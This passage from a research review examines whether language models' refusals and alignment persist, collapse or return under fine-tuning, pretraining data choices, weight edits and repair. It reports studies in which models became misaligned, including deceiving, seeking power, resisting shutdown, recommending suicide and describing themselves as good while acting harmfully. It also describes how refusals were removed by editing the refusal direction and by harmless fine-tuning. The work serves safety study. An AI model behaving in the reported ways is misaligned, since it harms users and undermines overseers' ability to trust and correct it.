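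| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the ordinary model had no strong tendency either way. The documents about well-behaved AIs created one, and it extended to scenarios the documents did not cover.

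All four models then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, 9% of the time compared with 34%.

Two other results don't fit the spring analogy. After post-training, the model pretrained on documents about badly behaved AIs was less misaligned than the ordinary one, whereas a return toward pretraining would have made it more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. In some cases, these documents did cause lasting harm when the researchers added them late.

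The amount of text also mattered less than its position. Adding the documents about well-behaved AIs only in the last 1% of base training used about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding them throughout. After post-training, the misalignment rates were nearly the same, at 15.2% and 13.2%. If stiffness depended on dataset size, the gap should have been much larger.

The benefit may have lasted partly because post-training did not work against it. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests from users, whereas the test covered deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. In harder tests, the better tendencies survived further training on harmless data, but pretraining on text about well-behaved AIs did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

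A disposition can appear across many situations without being durable. The documents and stories that Kutasov and colleagues used in *Teaching Claude Why* improved behaviour well beyond their own subject matter. Tice's documents did too, but they gave no protection against narrow harmful training.

That failure concerns resistance to damage. Rebound is a separate prediction, because a model could be as easy to misalign as any other and still recover sooner. Researchers could test this by misaligning two models to the same degree, one ordinary and one pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs, then training both on the same text unrelated to safety. If pretraining determines where a model returns to, the second model should recover faster or more completely.

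## Whether safety behaviour returns by itself during later training

If a fine-tuned model tends to drift back toward an earlier stage, and that stage was safe, the model might regain its refusals without anyone repairing it. Customers often fine-tune the same model more than once, so a later round of training on an unrelated task could undo the damage from an earlier one.

Safety behaviour returns spontaneously only if the later training data neither includes refusals nor shows good conduct on other matters. Refusals teach the lost behaviour directly, so the result is an ordinary repair, even if nobody intended it. The model can also generalise from good conduct on other matters, as when correct health advice realigned a model trained on insecure code.

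The same training example can have different effects depending on what earlier fine-tuning damaged. An Alpaca answer about removing a stain is an example of good conduct for a model that has learned to give malicious advice, but for a model that has lost its refusals, it is another example of doing what the user asks. Nearly all the repairs of emergent misalignment used competent, helpful answers, so they are weak evidence about whether safety behaviour returns by itself.

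### Spurious forgetting

The main reason to expect safety behaviour to return by itself is that models often keep what they appear to have forgotten. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a new language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then trained it on 20,000 people it had not seen before.

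Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it at various points, trained each copy briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored close to 100%, and a copy from the end of training scored 96%. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's, so the model must have kept the facts. The researchers conclude that it had lost *task alignment*, the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question. They call such losses *spurious forgetting*.

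Without the retraining, accuracy on the old questions rose only from about 10% to 20% as training on the new people continued, even though the new questions required the same skill. Larger rebounds occurred when the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight different tasks in turn. Accuracy on a task sometimes fell to zero and then rose again during later training.

They also repeated the obedient-agent experiment of Qi and colleagues (2023) on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful instructions. Training the damaged model on these refusals for ten passes brought its score back to about 99%.

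This repair used safety data, so the safety behaviour didn't return by itself. The result is also weaker evidence than the biography experiment that the original learning survived fine-tuning, because a model can learn a general rule from ten examples of refusal but can't work out someone's birthday from those of ten other people.

### Old facts that return while a model learns new ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, produced a much clearer spontaneous recovery, again with invented biographies. They trained a small model on two groups of people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. For example, each group had its own list of cities for home towns. They then trained the model only on new people, whose answers came from group B's lists.

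Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly eroded. Group A never reappeared in the training data. When the new people's answers came from both sets of lists, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily.

The researchers reproduced all three phases in a two-layer network that works like a lookup table. Each fact has a key (whom and what the question is about) and a value (the answer). The pattern needs three ingredients, and removing any one of them breaks it:

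- *Shared structure in the keys.* Questions about home towns resemble one another, whoever they concern.
- *Concentrated new answers.* The answers to the new facts all lie in one part of the vocabulary.
- *Normalization.* The network rescales its internal state to a fixed length before reading out an answer.

The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

where μ is a direction common to all facts, eᵢ is a random direction specific to this one, and α sets how much the keys share. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, h = W₁k. The network rescales h, and the second layer turns it into probabilities for the possible answers.

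Learning a new fact b changes W₁, which also moves the hidden state of every old fact whose key overlaps with b's. For an old fact a, with n new facts in training,

rate of change of hₐ = −(1/n) Σ (k_b · kₐ) δ_b ≈ −α · δ̄

Here δ_b is the gradient of the loss on new fact b with respect to its hidden state, and δ̄ is the average of these gradients. The approximation holds because the fact-specific parts of different keys are almost perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about α.

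The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together. This *common shift* pushes the network's predictions toward the part of the vocabulary that contains the new answers. Group A's answers lie elsewhere, so the network stops producing them, although the differences between Group A's facts remain almost unchanged. If the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, their gradients largely cancel and there is no collapse.

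### Why the shift withdraws

Normalization fixes the length of the hidden state, so a larger common part leaves less room for the part that identifies each fact. Let s be the size of the common shift and σ the size of the individual part. For a hidden state with d entries, Palit and colleagues derive

rate of change of s = α√d · σ(σγ_shared − sγ_own) ÷ (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

The quantity γ_shared measures how much the shared direction favours the correct answers to the new facts over the network's current predictions, and γ_own measures the same thing for the individual parts.

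At first, γ_shared is positive because moving toward the correct part of the vocabulary improves the predictions. It soon falls to about zero because the shared direction can't distinguish between the answers within that part. Meanwhile, γ_own is negative because the individual components of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Shrinking these components improves the predictions, so the shift keeps growing.

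Once the network has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers and γ_own becomes positive. A large shift now drowns out correct information, so the same training that created the shift reduces it, and group A's answers reappear. Without normalization, the equation becomes

rate of change of s = α · γ_shared

Nothing then pulls the shift back, and the collapse is permanent.

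Recovery is only partial because each old fact also undergoes small changes of its own. These accumulate throughout training and eventually cause the erosion.

Two tests on the small language model support this account. Subtracting the average change in output scores across group A's facts removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Varying the learning rate and batch size changed the number of steps to the lowest point by a factor of three, but the lowest point still came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts, as expected if learning those facts ends the collapse.

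### Recovery in a pretrained model

These experiments used artificial conditions, so the researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on ordinary text. They tracked real facts that it already knew while training it on new ones. In one run, the new facts paired invented people with randomly chosen companies, cities, countries and languages. In another, they were about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know.

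Recall of the old facts dropped in both runs but recovered only in the run with invented people. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the names contain hints about the answers. A car model's name suggests a carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping the model choose an answer, and training never reverses the shift. An invented person's name gives no hint about their randomly chosen employer. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

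However, the old facts had mostly survived in both runs. Each weight update can be broken into directions of different strength, and removing the strongest direction from every update restored most of the lost facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Most of the loss in the run with products was therefore reversible, but further training on the products did not reverse it.

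### How far refusals meet these conditions

Palit and colleagues demonstrated this recovery for facts, so extending it to refusals is speculative. The conditions for a collapse seem to be present in ordinary fine-tuning. Language models of this kind use normalization, and chat prompts share a template. Nearly all the replies in harmless instruction data comply, so the new answers tend to open in the same way. A shared shift toward compliance would also fit the finding by Guo and colleagues that the refusal signal survived harmless fine-tuning but a stronger compliance signal overtook it.

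The condition for recovery is harder to meet, because an instruction reveals far more about its answer than an invented name reveals about a home town. A request for a soup recipe, for example, calls for ingredients and cooking steps. If such hints prevented recovery in the run with products, ordinary instructions should prevent it too, and the theory would predict that refusals disappear early and do not return. Refusals might be more likely to return during training on arbitrary facts, but few customers would choose that as a fine-tuning task.

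Abro and Tahir's results with their noise filter also make it unlikely that a common shift explains most of the lost refusals in the models they tested. A common shift should be concentrated in the strongest pattern of a fine-tuning update, but the filter recovered most of the lost refusals while leaving the strongest patterns in place. However, refusal rates in those models had fallen by at most 15 percentage points, and a near-total collapse could have a different cause. Removing only the strongest pattern from the update of a model that had lost nearly all its refusals would test this directly.

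### Lost refusals under further training

In Guo's experiments, refusals stayed largely lost whether the models trained on 100 harmless examples or 5,000. The same was true of a version of Llama that had learned to refuse through DPO. Its harmful-compliance rate rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and was 67.9% after 5,000.

In five of the six versions of Llama and Qwen that received full fine-tuning, the rate was 3 to 11 percentage points lower after 5,000 examples than after 100. This could be the start of a recovery, but the models had also lost much of their general ability by then, and poor answers may score as less harmful. LoRA preserved general ability much better, and with LoRA the rate was higher after 5,000 examples than after 100 in all six versions. Each amount of data had its own training run, so these results can't rule out a temporary recovery during training.

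A closer test is to damage a model's safety with one dataset and then train it on another. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* reports that harmfulness largely persisted through 2,000 further ordinary examples, although it fell more sharply when these were clinical questions and the learning rate was high. The sharper fall may mean that safety behaviour partly returned by itself. However, the test scored how harmful the answers were and did not count refusals, so the model's harmful answers may instead have become less useful.

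The largest reported return of refusals followed an edit to the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed or weakened the refusal direction in five chat models and then trained them in one of two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on the instruction dataset OpenOrca for 1,024 updates. The other was about 420 steps of RLHF. These are the shares of 100 harmful requests that each model refused:

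| Model | Original | Original, then OpenOrca | Edited | Edited, then OpenOrca | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 99% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 99% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 96% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 98% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 79% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

On average, training on OpenOrca raised the refusal rate of the edited models from 6% to 61%. But Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals. With ten examples per update, the models would have seen about ten refusals, and ten were enough to repair Llama-2-7B-Chat. The clearest sign that the data taught refusal is that SOLAR's refusal rate also rose without the edit, from 60% to 79%.

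Training on OpenOrca can also weaken refusals, as it did in the Llama 2 chat model that Lyu and colleagues tested. Training on a few refusals among many compliant answers might raise the refusal rate of a model that hardly ever refuses and lower the rate of one that nearly always does. However, the two studies used different models and test requests, and OpenOrca did not weaken refusals in most of the unedited models that Glass tested.

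RLHF restored almost none of the safety behaviour, although the reward model gave harmful answers low scores. During RLHF, a model learns from its own answers, so a model that almost never refuses has few refusals to reinforce. Glass and colleagues warn against treating the results as a comparison of the two training methods, because the datasets and settings also differed.

Refusals returned during fine-tuning on OpenOrca, but not because the training undid the edit. On average, it restored only about 1% of the original weights' strength along the refusal direction. The models must have recovered their refusals through some other mechanism, which the researchers did not identify. The researchers also did not vary the share of refusals in the data. Repeating the experiment with every refusal removed from OpenOrca would show whether any of the return was spontaneous.

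*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether safety behaviour returns by itself, although the damage came from pruning. The researchers deleted whole layers from four small chat models and retrained them on answers written by the undamaged originals. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts. After pruning, the four models refused between 29% and 51%. Retraining Qwen on a mixture that included safety data restored its original pattern of refusals. When the mixture had no safety data, the retrained Qwen refused 50%, about the level of the least affected pruned models.

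Other abilities did come back under the mixture without safety data. Qwen's score for calling software functions rose from zero to 58% of the original, because the mixture included examples of that skill. Training Qwen to imitate its original version on harmless tasks apparently wasn't enough to restore its refusals. The comparison with fine-tuning is loose, because deleting a quarter of a model's layers is a much cruder kind of damage.

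No published experiment appears to show a fine-tuned model clearly regaining its refusals from data that contains no refusals, partly because few researchers have looked. Most measure safety only at the end of training, but detecting a recovery like the one Palit and colleagues found would require repeated tests during training.

### Harmless data that makes misalignment worse

Later training can also move a model away from safe behaviour even when the training data is harmless. Wang and colleagues found this in the version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any further fine-tuning. About half of these answers recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with an ordinary problem, and most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions.

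Fine-tuning this model on harmless material written by people raised its misalignment rate to as much as three times the original level, while its answers stayed coherent. The faults were mostly of the same kinds as before, so the training seems to have amplified an existing tendency. Synthetic datasets of correct answers lowered the rate or left it about the same. Knowing that training data is harmless therefore isn't enough to predict how it will affect a model that already has a bad tendency.

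The ordinary GPT-4o also became mildly misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training on human-written data, but it became incoherent at the same time. When the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, the remaining misalignment was below 1%. One model trained on ordinary Python functions advised a user to deter a trespassing neighbour by urinating on the lawn every morning. Answers like this are closer to rambling than to malice, and the toxic persona feature was barely active in these models.

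A mismatch in writing style may be part of the cause. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o minimally reword four of the human-written datasets, and training on the reworded versions produced less incoherence and misalignment. Researchers would need to rule out this effect before attributing a change in alignment to neutral data, for example by using text the model had written itself.

Testing whether safety behaviour returns by itself after emergent misalignment would also require training the model on data that shows no helpful behaviour, such as tables of river levels or lists of invented names.

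The timing of emergent misalignment makes a recovery like the one seen with facts less likely. In Palit's experiments, recall of the old facts collapsed before the model had learned the new material and recovered as it learned it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested models at intervals during fine-tuning and found that misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly mastered the narrow task. Only 2 of 12 open-weight models developed it consistently. In experiments with medical data, stopping early would have avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

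## What easy reversal and persistence say about the two readings

Ten examples of refusals can restore a chat model's lost refusals, and about 120 samples of secure code can realign a misaligned GPT-4o. The thin-layer and switchable-character readings both predict such quick repair, so it doesn't show that safety was only ever a thin layer. A little training could either restore a thin layer or reselect a character that the model still holds.

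### Why quick repair decides little

How far a finding should move someone from one reading to the other depends on how probable each reading makes it:

odds after = odds before × P(finding | thin layer) ÷ P(finding | switchable character)

Suppose, for illustration, that quick repair has a probability of 0.9 if the thin-layer reading is true and 0.8 if the switchable-character reading is true. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so someone who started at even odds should end up 53% confident in the thin-layer reading. Repeating the experiment on other models adds little, because after one success, another is likely under either reading.

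If good answers on an unrelated subject also repaired the model, confidence in the thin layer would fall from 53% to 22%. This assumes that such a repair has a probability of 0.2 if safety is a control over particular outputs and 0.8 if repair works by reselecting a decent character, a likelihood ratio of 0.25.

The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that fine-tuning erased the earlier safety training and the repair taught it afresh.

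### What each reading predicts

Some observations distinguish the two readings better than the speed of repair does. Both readings are vague enough to fit several outcomes, so these predictions come from the simplest version of each.

| Observation | Thin layer | Switchable character | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that restores good behaviour | Examples of the lost behaviour | Any good conduct | Refusals for refusal loss; almost any good answers for emergent misalignment |
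| Whether behaviours change together | Only those the layer controlled | All those the character implies | Largely together, but deception and self-description can diverge |
| Whether a prompt is enough | Yes, if it changes how the reply opens | Yes, if it evokes the Assistant | Often for refusals; little tested for emergent misalignment |
| What remains after repair | Faults on inputs unlike the repair data | A whole character that a cue can recall | Rare but varied misbehaviour under cues from the bad data |
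| Cost of damage and repair | About equal | Lower for the more familiar character | Repair often looks cheaper, but few comparisons are fair |

### The same data can remove refusals and cure misalignment

Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers can weaken a model's refusals, but it can also reverse emergent misalignment. In the routing study by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples removed most refusals from safety-trained models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a milder loss of refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on school maths problems. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, training on correct answers from nearly any subject and task brought emergent misalignment close to zero.

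The character reading explains the cure more easily than the damage. Suppose the Assistant might be either a careful character, who declines dangerous requests, or an obliging one, who grants them. If training works like Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds of the careful character by

P(answer | request, careful) ÷ P(answer | request, obliging)

Both characters would give the same recipe for soup, so this factor is 1, and a hundred such examples should not affect refusals. In Guo's experiments, they did. A defender of the reading could reply that Alpaca's short, unguarded answers are weak evidence of a less careful author, which would put the factor slightly below 1.

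Good work on any subject, by contrast, is evidence against malice. If a malicious programmer writes secure code 90% of the time and a decent one always does (these numbers are also invented), 120 secure samples multiply the odds of malice by 0.9¹²⁰, or about three millionths.

The thin-layer reading has the opposite difficulty. Guo's output-routing account can explain why refusals are so easily lost and restored. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support. It reports several distinct internal directions associated with refusal, but steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

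Secure code, however, doesn't teach a model to connect harmful requests with refusals, and a question about one wish isn't a harmful request. The reading could treat the layer as a broader habit of answering like an assistant, which bad advice damages and any good advice restores. But if assistant-like answers strengthened the layer that produces refusals, fine-tuning on Alpaca, which also consists of such answers, should protect refusals instead of removing them.

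Guo and colleagues also argue that refusals are more fragile than other things a model learns in fine-tuning, but their results on a test of news knowledge are mixed. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score from 32.1 to 39.4, and training on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered it by only 1.5 points. Llama gained 1.6 points from fine-tuning and lost 6.4 after the Alpaca examples. Refusals may still be more fragile than most knowledge, but the Llama result shows that a small gain from fine-tuning can be lost easily even when it is unrelated to safety.

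Refusal loss and emergent misalignment therefore probably need at least partly different explanations. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment even in a model that had no refusal training. Results from EMERGE, the eight-behaviour benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, also support this. Fine-tuning on data that causes emergent misalignment changed each of the eight models' average refusal rates by between −6.3 and +3.8 percentage points. All three Gemma models misbehaved more while refusing slightly more often. These averages include many prompts that few models would refuse, so they could hide a larger drop on dangerous requests.

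Vaugrante and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on correct trivia answers restored the models' stated intentions much more fully than their behavior. Two kinds of damage would also explain this difference.

EMERGE also shows that the contrast between the two kinds of damage depends on how the fine-tuning is done. Domingues and colleagues measure a change in behaviour as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

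shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

Fine-tuning on bad answers gave an average shift of 0.233. Fine-tuning on good answers gave −0.023, and −0.016 on requests for dangerous content, so the harmless data did no general damage. The benchmark used adapters, a low learning rate and one pass through the data, whereas Guo's main experiments updated every weight over five passes at a learning rate five times as high. In Guo's adapter experiments, 100 Alpaca examples did far less harm. Harmless data can remove refusals, but only under some training recipes.

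### Whether the behaviours move as one

If fine-tuning selects a new character, the model's behaviours should change together, because someone who praises dictators is probably also willing to lie. The thin-layer reading can predict this too, if a single control had been holding back every bad behaviour. But then the fine-tuned model should behave much like the pretrained one. Zhang and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' harmlessness scores on individual questions, so one model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the other's.

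Domingues and colleagues measured how closely the eight behaviours move together. From the correlations between the shifts, they calculated

effective dimensions = (Σ λᵢ)² ÷ Σ λᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The result would be 1 if all eight behaviours moved in step and 8 if they were independent. It was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when the researchers shuffled the behaviour labels. A single shared dimension held 77.5% of the variation. Deception and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons followed it least closely.

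This is weaker support for a single character than it appears, because the calculation removes much of the relevant evidence. Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average profile, so the figure mainly reflects differences between models. Ministral-3-14B got much worse on nearly every behaviour, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any, perhaps because adapters have less effect on its architecture. Such differences in susceptibility would produce a strong shared dimension even if no model had adopted a character.

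The profiles also differ in ways that a single character doesn't explain. In a typical pair of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions, the shift on at least one behaviour differed by 0.28, four times the difference that resampling the test items would produce. In Gemma-4-31B, the average shift was 0.425 for deception and below 0.07 for everything else. The deception shift looks less dramatic in raw terms, since fine-tuning added only 12 percentage points to a failure rate that was already about 70%.

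A more direct test is whether a misaligned model's self-description matches its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of bad data. They asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI, and measured harm by the worst of ten answers to each of 350 questions.

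| Bad data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The researchers then showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. The financial model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time.

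The best reply for the character reading is that a deceitful character would claim to be good and disown its worst remarks. But that doesn't explain why training on bad legal advice would produce a character that lies about itself, while training on bad medical advice would produce one that admits it is bad. It also makes the reading harder to test, because any self-description would fit some character. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning can change harmful conduct more than it changes self-description. In a preliminary analysis, the internal directions for the two were nearly at right angles in every model.

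Dubiński and colleagues also found a gap between the identity models claimed and how they behaved. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When they restored the instruction and the format of the 90 questions, the models claimed to be Hitler almost every time but gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only 13% of the time. Some of those questions are so mild that even a dictator might give harmless answers, so the gap doesn't prove that the models adopted the character in name only.

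Costa and Vicente also challenge the idea of a clean switch. They repeatedly asked models the same questions while keeping the assigned role fixed. Fine-tuning on insecure code cut the consistency of the answers by 75% on average, but secure code also cut it by 60%, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. Large swings were also more common after insecure code. GPT-4o's answers to the same question ranged over at least four points of a 0-to-5 scale in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after secure code. However, a prompt assigned these roles, and the Assistant could have changed into a steadier character than any of them.

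In Askin's grid, misalignment spread more readily to new subjects than to new tasks, which is evidence against the idea of a single character that acts the same everywhere. This may be partly because some tasks leave little room for a harmful answer. For example, a model would struggle to write a coherent but harmful summary of a passage about mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a judge rate how much room each prompt left, and prompts with more room tended to get more misaligned answers.

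### Prompts and the cost of repair

Lyu's safety prompt removed most of the harmful compliance in a fine-tuned Llama, but this separates the two readings no better than quick repair does. The prompt may work by making the model more likely to open with a refusal, as the thin-layer reading holds, or by describing the character the developer wants, as the character reading holds. Steering is similarly ambiguous, though features with recognisable content give the character reading somewhat more support. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that steering single features brought misaligned models almost back to their original misalignment rates. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the causal features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

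Comparing how much training it takes to damage a model and to repair it looks more promising, because the character reading predicts that a model should return easily to a character it has practised at length. GPT-4o's recovery fits this prediction, but it was too quick for a reading that literally treats training as a tally of evidence. Each of the roughly 120 secure examples would have to count as much as 50 of the 6,000 insecure ones.

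Gradient training doesn't give every example equal weight. Once a model predicts insecure code well, more insecure examples barely change it, while a surprising secure example causes a large update. The character reading can therefore be consistent with quick repair, but only because of how training works, and that would make repair quick on the thin-layer reading too.

Comparisons of the training needed for damage and for repair are also weak. Answer length explained most of the speed of one repair in *An Emergent Mirage*, and Guo's repairs used a lower learning rate than the fine-tuning that caused the damage. Elasticity predicts the reverse asymmetry, with safety easier to lose than to regain. The evidence doesn't yet show that repair generally takes less training than damage, and even if it did, the difference would be hard to attribute to either reading.

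### What lingering misbehaviour could mean

Misbehaviour that survives retraining could come from a hidden character, a habit tied to certain inputs, or too little retraining. If it comes from a hidden character, the model should misbehave in many ways whenever a cue brings that character out. If it is a habit, it should depend on how closely a prompt resembles the bad training data, even in ways that don't affect the prompt's meaning. If the retraining was too short, the misbehaviour should keep shrinking as retraining continues.

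*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for a second character. It distinguishes *character*, the lasting disposition that a model learns, from *persona*, the part of it that shows in a given context. A model could then have a misaligned character that stays dormant on standard tests until some cue activates it. But a dormant character looks the same as an absent one until someone finds the cue.

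Dubiński and colleagues propose a weaker idea, *conditional personas*, in which a model learns to act as different characters in different contexts. This fits their finding that a coding cue brought out malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which a narrow coding habit wouldn't explain.

The cues look more like triggers for a habit. A prompt that meant the opposite of the training instruction could still bring out the unwanted persona, and so could "When roleplaying, be funny!" Those prompts share words or sentence structure with the original instruction but give no reason to impersonate a dictator. The cue may therefore work by resembling the training instruction, even though the behaviour it triggers is broad.

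Insufficient retraining could also explain the misalignment that remained in the repaired GPT-4o. Its misalignment under the coding cue fell as the researchers added chat data, and ended at 0.41%. At that rate, it is hard to tell whether the misalignment comes from a character that rarely appears or from the last traces of a habit.

The thin-layer reading can also explain residual misbehaviour. If a repair restores the right output only on prompts similar to its own examples, faults will remain on other prompts. This explains where the misbehaviour persists, but not why a formatting instruction should bring out hostility to humans in particular. Explaining that requires that something beneath the layer already links different kinds of bad behaviour, and characters learned in pretraining are an obvious candidate.

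### A thin mechanism that selects characters

The two readings are compatible if the model learns the characters in pretraining and a small mechanism selects among them. Because the mechanism is small, fine-tuning could easily change which character it selects, or change it back. Each character would involve many behaviours, which would explain why so many change at once.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives the most direct support for this mixed view. In it, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answer under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal state reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf did this for four unrelated domains, including code and sport, and reduced the differences in each to a four-dimensional subspace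 of the model's 5,120-dimensional internal state. The average overlap between the four subspaces was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

Nadaf then removed this shared part from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning:

h → h − UUᵀh

Removing the space spanned by a few directions that existed before fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random space of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared part to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. These directions were therefore enough to prevent the change or to cause it.

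A serious weakness of the prevention result is that the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour. Removing the directions may have stopped the model from learning that behaviour at all, rather than stopping it from generalising. The experiments used one model that had already been post-trained, so they don't establish that the structure came from pretraining.

Nadaf's measurements also fit poorly with selection by evidence. The first update on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on the same code with an educational request, but ordinary chat data pushed it further still. After 375 steps, the models trained with the educational request were, if anything, more misaligned, at 4.5–8.0% compared with 1.8–5.2% for those trained on insecure code without it.

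Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the disposition. In the clearest case, about 97% of the structure re-formed in the space the edit had cleared. This is expected if the rest of the network can rebuild the selector, which would make a thin mechanism easy to move but hard to delete.

Separately trained models may share such a mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found similar misalignment directions in models fine-tuned on different data and used directions from one model to suppress misalignment in another. The paper also notes that two models can use the same components for different purposes, so overlap alone doesn't establish a common cause.

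The mixed view can explain the contrast between the two kinds of damage if refusing has its own output control, downstream of the selector. Harmless training could then disturb that control without displacing the Assistant, while training on bad advice could move the selector and still leave many refusals intact. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that fine-tuning on bad data suppressed features related to both safety and the assistant's identity, which suggests that the separation isn't complete.

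Having two mechanisms makes it easier to explain any result after the fact, but the view still rules out some results. Training on good answers without refusals should remove malice but not restore lost refusals, which fits both Guo's long runs on Alpaca and the realigned trivia models. It is harder to explain the models from Weckauff and colleagues that act badly but describe themselves as good. If behavior and self-description vary separately, the mechanism would need at least one setting besides the selector that chooses between whole characters.
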